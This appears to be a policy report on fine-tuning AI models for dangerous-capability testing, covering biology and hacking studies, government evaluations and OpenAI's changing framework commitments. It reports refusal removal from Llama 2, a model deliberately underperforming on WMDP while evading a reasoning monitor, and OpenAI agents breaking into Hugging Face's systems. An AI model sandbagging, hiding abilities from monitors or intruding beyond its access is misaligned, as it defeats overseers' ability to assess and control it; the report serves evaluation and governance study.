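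The results are compatible on that second question. In both studies, fine-tuning brought weaker models closer to the best closed models of the time, but Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss stayed below o3, and Zhuo and colleagues' models stayed below Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Someone could train gpt-oss and Qwen3-32B on the same examples and report both measures to find out how much of the remaining difference between the studies' results is due to scoring.

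### Biology since 2023

The best-known early experiment in biology was a hackathon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave 17 people one to three hours to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. Participants ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. They were given two versions of Meta's Llama-2-70B, then the largest model with public weights. One was the ordinary chat version, and the other, nicknamed Spicy, had been fine-tuned to remove its refusals.

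Gopal and colleagues told participants to state openly that they wanted to cause harm. Even Llama 2 could recognise such blatant requests, so it could stand in for a future model with near-perfect safeguards. Llama 2 nearly always refused, while Spicy, the fine-tuned version, nearly always tried to help. All but one of the participants who summed up their experience found Spicy much more helpful.

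None of the participants obtained enough information to get the virus, though one came very close. Where participants had missed something important, the researchers questioned Spicy themselves and found that it could supply the answer when asked the right question. Because the researchers already knew what to ask and which answers were wrong, this is better evidence of what the model contained than of what a novice could have learned from it. Participants lost a lot of time to invented citations and false facts.

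The researchers had also trained Spicy further on academic virology papers, which did not appreciably improve its accuracy or abilities. Removing the refusals cost about $200, and the virology training about $20. OpenAI later found much the same with gpt-oss. But a $20 run is weak evidence that more training would not have helped. It may have used too little material, or mostly papers that were already in the model's training data.

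The experiment also can't show how much the model added to an ordinary web search, because every participant could use both models and search the web. Llama 2 is now a very old model. The result is useful mainly because it established early and cheaply that refusals offer little protection once the weights are public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still makes that point. It adds that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, and that the worry is about highly motivated attackers.

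More recent outside work has mostly tested whether fine-tuning can restore knowledge that a developer has tried to keep out of a model. In O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*, language models trained from the start without the dangerous text withstood much more fine-tuning than models that had learned it first.

The same question arises for biological-sequence models, which learn from protein or gene sequences instead of ordinary text and can help to predict or design new ones. They don't hold conversations, so there are no refusals to remove. A developer who wants to release one safely may instead leave sequences from dangerous organisms out of its training data. UK AISI assessed this filtering in open-weight protein models in October 2026. It found that filtering weakened the dangerous abilities and largely spared the others, but was "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

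This result is less encouraging than the one for language models, though the two aren't directly comparable. It matters less if an attacker would need to fine-tune on a large collection of the sequences that the developer left out, since he may then already be an expert. If a few public ones are enough, filtering would add only a small delay.

### What government testers have done

UK AISI staff have fine-tuned models in research, including in the sandbagging contest, and the institute recommends the practice. In its advice on managing the risks of open-weight models, AISI says that auditors who can only query a model cannot assess what would happen if someone modified it. Full access to the model gives better estimates of the worst case.

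It is less clear whether government testers fine-tune when they assess a particular new model. UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes no fine-tuning, though they may have done some without reporting it. They published their first results on 23 July 2026, before Moonshot was due to release the weights, and say that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. Without the weights, they would have found it hard to fine-tune the model.

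Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the hacking tasks, so removing refusals would have made little difference to its scores, as with gpt-oss. The results give some indication of what further training in hacking could add, but the question remains open.

One test was a simulated company network with an attack path of 32 steps, which a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest US models, and completed the whole path in one of ten attempts. Reinforcement learning can build on this sort of occasional success, so an attacker with a similar practice network might be able to make the model much more reliable there. (The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so doing well on it is easier than attacking a real company.)

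The other test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, but it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choosing on the target. The strongest models did this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Reinforcement learning might therefore have no successes to reward here, and an attacker would probably need worked examples from a better model. If so, the released model's average score is a poor predictor of how much training could improve it, and testers would have to look at the results on individual tasks.

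CAISI has also tested models whose weights were already public. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran three DeepSeek models from local copies of the weights instead of through the vendor's service. It compared them with US models on 19 benchmarks and found the widest gaps in software engineering and hacking. In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind the leading US models. An evaluator with local copies needs only training data and time to fine-tune them, but running a model locally does not show that the evaluator fine-tuned it.

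Whether a model was tested as released or after further training matters for estimates of how far open models are behind closed ones. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, which suggests a lag of about four months. If AISI tested GLM-5.2 as released, an attacker who trained it further might be less than four months behind, because Zhuo and colleagues raised an older open model's score by almost half with a few hundred examples.

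Other official and semi-official tests leave the same uncertainty. Wei and colleagues reviewed how earlier evaluators had tried to improve models' scores. For the British and American institutes' joint test of OpenAI's o1 in 2024, they list ten attempts per task and up to 100 rounds of interaction, but no training of the model on its own successes. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models, and all the versions it lists are the developers' own. It reports that none crossed the lab's early-warning line for hacking, but that the lab could not rule this out for most of them in biology and chemistry. If those results describe the models only as released, fine-tuning could overturn the reassuring result on hacking.

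Zhang points out that governments recognise restricting the release of weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but have no clear procedure for deciding when to do it. Testing only the released version would be a weak basis for that decision, because the people who worry governments most could modify the model before using it.

### Access to closed models

Outsiders who test a closed model depend on the developer for access, as they did with GPT-4 in 2023. In Asterisk's account, the testers could not fine-tune the model, so they made corrections by hand and had to guess how much to correct each time. Too little correction would lead them to underestimate the model, while too much would mean they were measuring their own skill.

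Access to a closed model can take several forms, and each allows a different kind of test.

| What the outsider gets | What they can measure | What they still can't measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | The released model, with its safeguards | What it could do without refusals, or after training |
| A version with fewer or no refusals | What the model can do when it cooperates | The effect of further training |
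| Fine-tuning on the developer's machines | The effect of whatever training the developer permits | The effect of training that the developer blocks |
| The weights | The effect of any change that the outsider can afford | What people with more skill, data or time could do |

For their comparison with Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI had access close to that in the second row. They tested the closed US models with "system-level safeguards disabled", so that the models would refuse less and show more of what they could do. This is more access than an ordinary customer gets, but it may be less than a helpful-only model would give. System-level safeguards are typically filters around a model that block certain requests or answers, so disabling them doesn't remove any refusals the developer has trained into the model.

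Moving from the second row to the third can change the result, as it did in the sandbagging contest once the testers could train the models. Wei and colleagues' small budget suggests that, for small models at least, getting permission is a bigger obstacle than getting computing power. Larger models cost more to train, and a developer may be reluctant to let anyone create a dangerous version of its best model, since someone would then have to keep that version secure.

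A developer can instead do the training itself and let outsiders review its method. METR reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss study this way and had to rely on OpenAI to try anything it suggested. A reviewer in that position can find mistakes in the method but can't easily discover that a completely different one would have worked better.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company. These evaluators could in principle have any of the four kinds of access, but the promise does not by itself include fine-tuning. Evaluators given a helpful-only model but no permission to fine-tune it would still be in the second row of the table. To run their own worst-case test, they would need that permission and enough computing power and time to train the model properly. In biology they would also need good training data, and unless they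 brought their own, they would be limited to what the developer had collected.

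## What developers have promised and what rules require

Developers write their own safety frameworks and can change them. In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models. It changed that wording in April 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have their own frameworks, which may make different commitments.

How much work a promise about this kind of testing requires depends on its wording. A developer that promises only to "elicit" a model's capabilities can choose any method it likes. A promise to test a version that doesn't refuse rules out the weakest tests, but the developer can still use a helpful-only model without fine-tuning it further. Only a promise to fine-tune for a particular area of risk, such as virology or hacking, commits the developer to anything like the work OpenAI did on gpt-oss. OpenAI has used all three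 wordings.

### The promise of December 2023

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, OpenAI sorted dangerous abilities into four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. It said it would rate each model in each category from low to critical, once without safety measures and once with them.

OpenAI's promise to fine-tune applied to the rating without safety measures. OpenAI wanted this rating to reflect the "worst known case", meaning a model specifically tailored to the domain. It therefore said it would test base models with good prompts and "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" (the way of using the model to cause harm), with no mitigations in place. A helpful-only model would not have been enough, because it is not tailored to a domain.

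OpenAI's promise also covered models whose weights it did not plan to release. It planned to repeat the tests before, during and after training, including whenever a model's "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as extra computing power, had more than doubled. Taken literally, this could require 24 fine-tuned versions of a new model with 64 times the effective compute of the last one, because the model would go through six doublings and be tested in four categories.

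If a model rated high before safety measures, OpenAI had to protect it better against theft and could not release it until safety measures had brought the rating down to medium. If a model rated critical, OpenAI could not develop it further without sufficient safeguards. So if a fine-tuned version had rated high where the helpful-only version rated medium, OpenAI would have had to spend more money and perhaps more time.

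But OpenAI did not specify how much training it would do, on what data, or which attacker it had in mind. Even a $20 training run on virology papers, like the one by Gopal and colleagues, would arguably have satisfied the wording.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI kept the promise. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman quotes it and says OpenAI "ignored" the part about fine-tuning. He gives no evidence for this in that passage, and he openly distrusts the company. If he relied on what OpenAI had published, he could know that it had not reported such tests, but not whether it had run them. Steven Adler's similar complaint about AI companies has the same weakness.

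An audit could have settled the question, and in 2023 OpenAI promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluations by reproducing the results or reviewing the methods. Stein-Perlman writes that OpenAI also ignored this commitment. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promises to work with outside evaluators only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and when this is "available and feasible". Stein-Perlman calls the new wording weaker but more honest.

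### What version 2 kept and what it dropped

OpenAI published version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025. According to Section 3.1, OpenAI aims for its tests to approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model could get out of the AI model. It tests with the highest-capability settings, the best scaffolds available, and a version of the model with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals".

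OpenAI mentions fine-tuning once in this section, in brackets. It writes that it should adapt its methods to the access it expects attackers to have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

For closed models, OpenAI replaced its promise of domain-specific fine-tuning with a promise to remove refusals. It no longer promises to train a closed model to be better at something dangerous, though removing refusals may itself require training, as it did for gpt-oss. For open-weight models, OpenAI still includes fine-tuning, but only as an example of what it "should" do, and without saying that the training would be in biology or hacking.

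The new wording is an improvement in one respect, because a test against "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" at least requires OpenAI to have an attacker in mind. In 2023 it had not named one. In the gpt-oss study, less than four months after the new wording, OpenAI went beyond the minimum that the brackets suggest by specifying the attacker and training the model in the dangerous fields themselves.

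OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, does not mention the change to fine-tuning. Neither does the framework's change log, which has 12 items. The sixth says that OpenAI is providing "more detail on our capability elicitation approach" and will consider a range of techniques. Someone who read only the log would not learn that a promise had gone. (OpenAI presents the items as key changes, so it did not claim that the list was complete.)

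OpenAI did not explain the new wording, but its announcement hints at a reason. OpenAI said it was improving its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and needed tests that could keep up. Version 2 therefore relies on automated "scalable evaluations", each with a preset score at which the model may have reached a threshold. Slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and work by outside experts, then check the automated results. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) similarly separates monitoring for leading indicators from deeper capability assessment. Training a separate version of every model for every danger would be hard to fit into a fast automated process. It could be done as a deep dive, but OpenAI does not list it as one.

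Two other parts of version 2 could still lead OpenAI to fine-tune a closed model. Section 3.2, which lists the releases the framework covers, includes "enabling finetuning" for an existing model among the changes that can require a new assessment. The other part concerns expected access. If that access determines how hard OpenAI tests, OpenAI should arguably fine-tune a model itself before selling fine-tuning to customers, but the only example the framework gives is the release of weights.

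The other part is about sandbagging, which OpenAI lists as a subject for research. It proposes either finding a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging or using a cautious upper estimate of the model's true score, but it calls this only a "potential response" and doesn't name a method. In the contest run by Taylor and colleagues, the testers made real progress only once they could fine-tune, so OpenAI would have good reason to try fine-tuning if it suspected a closed model of hiding its abilities.

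### Whether closed models need the stronger test

The narrower promise is easy to defend if nobody outside OpenAI can train the model. Someone who can only type prompts can't run a reinforcement-learning project on it, so testing the model as if they could will overstate the danger. Someone who stole the model could train it, but version 2 addresses theft separately by requiring special security controls for models that reach High.

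However, OpenAI requires those controls only after it has rated a model High, and it can rate a closed model without any domain-specific fine-tuning. The framework would not require the strongest protection for a model that scores just below High, even if a thief could push it over the threshold with a few weeks of training. Under the 2023 wording, the fine-tuned score would have counted towards the decision to strengthen security.

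In the invented biology test, where the threshold is 55, the 2023 wording would have required a developer to fine-tune the model and test it, giving a score of 60. Under version 2, a developer that keeps the model's weights closed could test only the helpful-only model, which scores 45, and report that the model was below the threshold.

OpenAI partly allows for this. It says it treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolds and methods keep improving, and that it accounts for this uncertainty in its assessments. Stein-Perlman objects that the purpose of a dangerous-capability test is to establish an upper bound. He proposes a safety buffer, a conservative estimate of the number of points better elicitation would add to the score. In the invented example, a 10-point buffer would bring the helpful-only model up to the threshold.

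It is hard to choose the size of the buffer without doing the training. Training added at most 4.6 points to gpt-oss in biology, but 9.9 to Qwen3-32B in hacking. A developer could fine-tune one model from each generation, measure the gain and use it as the buffer for the others. This would be much cheaper than fine-tuning every model, but it would fail if an untested model gained unusually much from training. OpenAI has not promised to do this in either version.

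Stein-Perlman also thinks OpenAI would do better to have a buffer than to insist on finishing every test before release because, he says, it has rushed tests in the past to avoid a delay. Rushing matters more for fine-tuning than for a test that only asks the model questions, since a rushed training run can produce a low score that is mistaken for a limit of the model.

### The framework written for regulators

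On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). It does not replace the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI calls the older framework the foundation of its approach and says it includes practices beyond what the law requires.

In the newer document, OpenAI again treats one-time elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling", but does not mention removing refusals or fine-tuning models for tests. This document, which OpenAI offers as evidence of legal compliance, therefore contains only the general promise. The more specific ones are in the framework that OpenAI describes as its own approach. OpenAI may use the same tests for both, since it says the two documents together describe its practices.

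OpenAI did add something close to Stein-Perlman's buffer. It says it builds in "appropriate safety margins", such as treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule this out, but it doesn't give the size of any margin. This caution makes fine-tuning less important for a model that OpenAI already treats as dangerous, but doesn't help if OpenAI relies on a weak test to conclude that a model is below the threshold.

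The governance framework covers smaller disasters than the older Preparedness Framework does. Its definition of systemic risk includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the governance framework's Tier 2 threshold for biology repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of High almost word for word.

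Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI would have tested versions of its models fine-tuned to persuade. In version 2, it removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the risk through its usage policies and investigations. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument entirely unconvincing. OpenAI includes "harmful manipulation" in the governance framework, but suggests that monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand.

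The table gives OpenAI's exact words.

| Document | Date | Wording | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework (Beta) | 18 December 2023 | "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" | Domain-specific fine-tuning, for open and closed models |
| Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals" | Removal of refusals |
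| Preparedness Framework, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | "doing finetuning if the weights will be released" | Fine-tuning of an unspecified kind, as an example, for open weights |
| Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" | Elicitation, with no method named |

### Binding rules, voluntary codes and public reports

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's AI Act are binding on the developers they cover. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

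OpenAI uses the governance framework in both California and the EU. In California, it serves as the company's "Frontier AI Framework", which documents how OpenAI assesses and manages catastrophic risks. In the EU, it is the public summary of a safety and security framework, which suggests that a fuller version exists. OpenAI says it will review the document at least every 12 months and publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. Applying the same standard to the Preparedness Framework would require OpenAI to explain changes like the 2025 change to fine-tuning, if it considered them material.

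For each model that these rules cover, OpenAI records its risk assessment in a Safety and Security Model Report, which California's law calls a transparency report. OpenAI says it also publishes details in system cards or other reports, so fine-tuning tests that a system card leaves out may still appear in the Model Report. OpenAI decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. For models under the EU rules, it will also update a report if something has materially undermined its grounds for accepting the risk, for example if further training changes the model's capabilities, as could happen with its specialised cybersecurity models.

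In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations in each category and its reasons for releasing the model. It can redact or summarise this information to protect safety or intellectual property. It does not explicitly promise to always disclose which version of the model it tested or any training it gave that version. A reader could argue that "scope of testing" includes both, but OpenAI could satisfy the wording without saying whether it had fine-tuned the model.

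| Text | Status | What OpenAI says it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding law | The governance framework, and details of its assessments |
| EU AI Act | Binding law | See the Code of Practice |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign | A summary of its safety and security framework |
| Preparedness Framework | Company policy | Scope and results of testing and reasons for release, with possible redactions |

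OpenAI's account of the rules doesn't mention fine-tuning, but regulators may still ask for it. The Code has an appendix on model evaluations that OpenAI doesn't reproduce. The Code also treats versions of a model with few or no safeguards as relevant to risk, so a developer that had tested only the released version would have a hard time arguing that it had followed the Code.

OpenAI's governance framework names only the California and EU rules, so it gives no guidance on New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI says it also drew on the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The NIST framework is voluntary and very general, and is separate from NIST's guidance on the misuse of AI models.

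### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes its new safety work to a break-in by OpenAI agents into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity.

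OpenAI's announced changes mostly concern controlling models during training and testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they include software that checks every token, or piece of text, and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, which adds roughly 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI had not monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face this way because it had underestimated what the model could do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI plans to add the new safeguards to the framework, and The Next Web adds that outside organisations will take part in the revision.

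Neither The Next Web nor Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports any change to fine-tuning tests. OpenAI had already rewritten the framework's passage on fine-tuning in 2025, though both reports describe the framework as dating mostly from 2023.

The new controls could still affect such tests. The Next Web reports that OpenAI now requires the monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as one called Sol. Read literally, that includes reinforcement learning meant to make a model as dangerous as possible for a test. Monitoring would raise the cost of a run that used $1 million of computing to about $1.2 million. The added cost is small for watching a model that OpenAI had deliberately trained to hack, and the events at Hugging Face are a good argument for paying it. Those events also give developers a reason to avoid creating such models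 at all, and a new framework would need criteria for when the information is worth the danger.

OpenAI was still applying the existing framework two weeks later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity and linked to the announcement of version 2. Critical is the framework's highest level, so no fine-tuning result could have raised Astra's rating in that category. Fine-tuning could still show how much more dangerous a stolen copy might become, which would help OpenAI decide how much to spend on protecting the weights.

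OpenAI may also put some of its future promises in safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk of the kind used for aircraft and nuclear power. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI would like this documentation to become a full safety case and says it is working on a framework for the practice. A safety case that relied on a model being unable to do something would need to explain how hard OpenAI had tried to make the model do it. For a closed model, version 2 lets OpenAI give that explanation without having fine-tuned the model in the dangerous field.

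## What system cards say about fine-tuning

A developer that has fine-tuned a model to test it for dangerous capabilities would normally report this in the system card. In 2025, a former OpenAI employee and two non-profit organisations each reviewed what companies had published and found very little about such fine-tuning. OpenAI's 2026 system cards give more detail about which versions it tested, but they don't make clear whether it fine-tuned its main models for these tests.

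An entry such as "none mentioned" in a survey means that a company's documents don't mention the test, but the company may have run it without disclosing it.

### The surveys of 2025

In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Steven Adler compared companies' commitments with their public reports. He found that only OpenAI had committed to testing what he calls task-specific versions, which are trained to show how capable someone could make a model at a dangerous task. His example is designing new bioweapons, so the term includes domain-specific fine-tuning. He found limited evidence in the reports that OpenAI had kept this commitment.

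A commenter named Daniel, whose team was working on dangerous-capability tests in 2022, was surprised and sad that fine-tuning was still not the norm. He recalled telling colleagues at the time that the effort would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it. They agreed and said they would get to it eventually. His criticism applies more to low scores than to high ones, because a model that crosses a threshold without fine-tuning has still crossed it.

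In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, compared seven companies on which model version they had tested and whether they mentioned fine-tuning for specific domains or tasks.

| Company | Version tested | Domain- or task-specific fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helpful-only | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI | Helpful-only | Not mentioned |
| Google DeepMind | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
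| Meta | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek | No tests reported | No tests reported |
| xAI | No tests reported | No tests reported |
| Zhipu AI | No tests reported | No tests reported |

None of the seven companies reported fine-tuning, but three of them reported no dangerous-capability tests, so the fairer count is none of the four that did. The institute cites only one system card each for Anthropic and OpenAI (OpenAI's was for o3 and o4-mini). A company could have fine-tuned an earlier model and reported it elsewhere.

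Anthropic had done this with Claude 3 in 2024. According to the institute, Anthropic's card no longer mentioned such training by 2025. Anthropic may have dropped the method or only stopped reporting it.

OpenAI's count also changed quickly. In August 2025 it published the gpt-oss study, which is still the fullest disclosure by a developer of fine-tuning a model to test for dangerous capabilities.

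In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute published new tables covering eight companies, adding Alibaba. The tables have no row for fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the July result had changed. They list "helpful-only" variants among Anthropic's methods for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the biology entry gives maximum verbosity as the example of elicitation.

In its November tables, the institute also notes that the final safety tests for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI used "the same model version that was released". This seems to mean that the companies tested the finished model instead of an earlier training snapshot. It can't mean that they tested only the model customers got, because the same column lists helpful-only variants for Anthropic.

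Information about further training would have been most useful in Google's entry. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached Google's threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks, but it had crossed the early-warning line below that threshold, so some training in hacking might have pushed it over. The institute's tables list the tools Google gave the model, but not whether Google trained it any further.

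FAR.AI, the research organisation that took part in the sandbagging contest, surveyed what companies reported about testing their models before and after applying safety measures. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) summarises the survey, which covered seven systems: OpenAI's o1 and Deep Research, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5, DeepSeek's R1, Qwen-2.5 and Llama 3.1. OpenAI reported both kinds of test for o1. Anthropic reported tests of a "low-refusal" version but did not define the term or report results for the model with its safeguards. Google reported only tests with safety measures in place.

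A company could meet FAR.AI's standard for tests before safety measures with a helpful-only model, so the survey doesn't show which companies did extra training in biology or hacking. Even a company's statement that it tested without safety measures could be unreliable. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, the longer paper behind the summary, notes that Meta described some Llama 3.1 hacking tests as "without guardrails", although the models still refused some requests.

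They also found that Google's cloud service let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro with no restrictions on the training data. Customers could therefore create versions of these models that Google's published tests did not cover.

The survey's case study shows how much fine-tuning could matter. Bowen and colleagues had no access to models without safety measures, so they used chemistry questions mild enough for models with those measures to answer. They set an illustrative danger threshold of 60%. GPT-4o and o1 scored between 70% and 75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. Because Claude and Gemini scored below the threshold and refused most dangerous requests, Bowen and colleagues suggested that they might be safe even with broader access. If that access included fine-tuning, Claude would reach the threshold with a gain of five percentage points and Gemini with a gain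 of 15. Nobody measured how much fine-tuning would have added to either score.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), first published on 3 September, covers the company's most capable widely released model. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI says it tried "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", but warns that "additional prompting or fine-tuning" might bring out more capabilities than the tests did.

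Neither statement makes clear whether OpenAI fine-tuned Astra for its tests. The word "including" allows for methods that OpenAI did not list. "Additional" could mean that OpenAI had already done some fine-tuning, or the word could apply only to prompting. In the part of the card on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI does not describe any version of Astra trained further in biology or hacking.

To test Astra against the High threshold in biology, OpenAI used a version that refused some questions, then adjusted the scores by counting every refusal as a correct answer. On the 60-question test of tacit knowledge, this raised the score from 63% to 90%. The model must have answered 38 questions correctly, refused or partly avoided 16, and got six wrong. Fine-tuning could have added very little to the adjusted score, since it already counted all the refusals as correct.

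The adjustment gives a reasonable upper limit on the score of a model that keeps the same knowledge but stops refusing. Training could raise the score above that limit by correcting wrong answers, which the adjustment leaves unchanged. On ProtocolQA, the test of debugging published protocols, Astra scored 41% before the adjustment and 45% after it, still below the 54% that OpenAI uses as an indicative threshold. The model had tried and failed to answer most of the remaining questions.

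OpenAI used a helpful-only version for some of its tests of the Critical threshold in biology. At that level, a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI can't test this directly, so it uses four prediction tasks:

- How well variants of AAV, a virus used to deliver gene therapies, will package themselves.
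- How mutations change the function of SHP2, a human protein.
- Which bat coronaviruses can enter cells carrying which animals' receptors.
- Which mutations will appear as a virus and its bacterial host's DNA evolve together.

The last test measures error, so a lower score is better.

| Test | Astra | Astra, helpful-only | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV packaging | 0.528 | Not given | 0.534 | 0.529 | 0.600 |
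| SHP2 function | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.273 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.463 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Virus and host evolution | 13.13 | 12.58 | 12.9 | 11.35 | 9.40 or less |

Removing refusals made little difference to Astra's scores, slightly improving two and lowering one. This is unsurprising, since the tasks involve data analysis that a model has no obvious reason to refuse. If anything would bring Astra closer to the thresholds, it is probably training on this kind of prediction.

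The AAV scores are the closest to the threshold. They are also nearly identical across three models, which suggests that the scores are limited by something other than the models' general ability, perhaps the data, the tools or the approach that all three take. The model gets 5,000 labelled examples and can write and run programs, so it can fit a small statistical model to the data. That gives it some of what fine-tuning would provide, without changing its weights. OpenAI could find out whether higher scores are possible by training a copy of the model on similar data for other viruses or proteins.

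A test that OpenAI is now retiring gives a clearer sign of poor elicitation. The model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told in the instructions that exactly one would. Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0%. If a correct answer means naming the true binder and no others, choosing one protein at random would score about 20%. A model could therefore get two-thirds of the way to OpenAI's old threshold of 30% just by learning to name a single protein, without any new knowledge of biology. OpenAI had noticed that some earlier snapshots of the model worked out the number of binders from a label in the testing software.

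OpenAI also describes results that make fine-tuning more valuable for testing Astra than for testing its predecessors. When researchers told Astra to underperform on WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that if Astra tried to hide its abilities, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

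These experiments show what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI doesn't report that Astra underperformed in the real tests. But because the monitor failed, OpenAI has less evidence that Astra's low scores weren't deliberate. Even a short training run on one of the Critical tests would give some protection against this, as the sandbagging contest showed.

SecureBio, one of OpenAI's outside testers, received a helpful-only version of Astra as well as the ordinary one. Outside testers often get less access than this. OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's work doesn't mention any further training, so SecureBio may not have been able to do any.

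### Models that OpenAI trained in biology or hacking

OpenAI also sells specialised models. These are the closest thing to public evidence of what extra training does to a closed model, although they aren't worst-case tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (3 June 2026) covers a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI trained further for life sciences research. OpenAI also trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it still refuses malicious requests. In a separate biology assessment, OpenAI rated Rosalind High but below Critical, the same as GPT-5.5.

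OpenAI writes that Rosalind "was not specifically trained on virology or biothreat creation". Developers rarely state that they did not do a particular kind of training, and this statement makes the risk assessment easier to interpret. Rosalind matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every biology risk test except virology troubleshooting. Training in drug discovery and genomics evidently did not carry over to virology, so the results are weak evidence of how a version deliberately trained in virology would perform.

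Rosalind scored 63.2% on a test of practical laboratory work, against 55.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't say whether this gain took a few thousand training examples or a few million, so nobody outside the company can judge how easily an attacker could train a stolen copy of GPT-5.5 to make a similar gain in virology.

The card also includes scores for GPT-5.5 Pro, which has about ten times as much computing power for each answer. OpenAI says that Rosalind "expectedly underperforms" Pro on these risk tests. The most dangerous version of a model may therefore be a general one with more computing power, and a developer that tests only the specialised version could miss it. A specialised version with Pro's computing power might do better than either, but OpenAI reports no such test.

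OpenAI has since made the Rosalind models more widely available. It announced in an update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) that they would leave research preview on 11 September and be available worldwide to organisations that pass its checks.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, its specialised hacking model, before publishing the model's system card. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes it as a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted defenders. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had evaluated the model before launch. The Next Web reported in August that OpenAI rated the model High, below Critical, and would later publish a system card, which would normally support such a rating.

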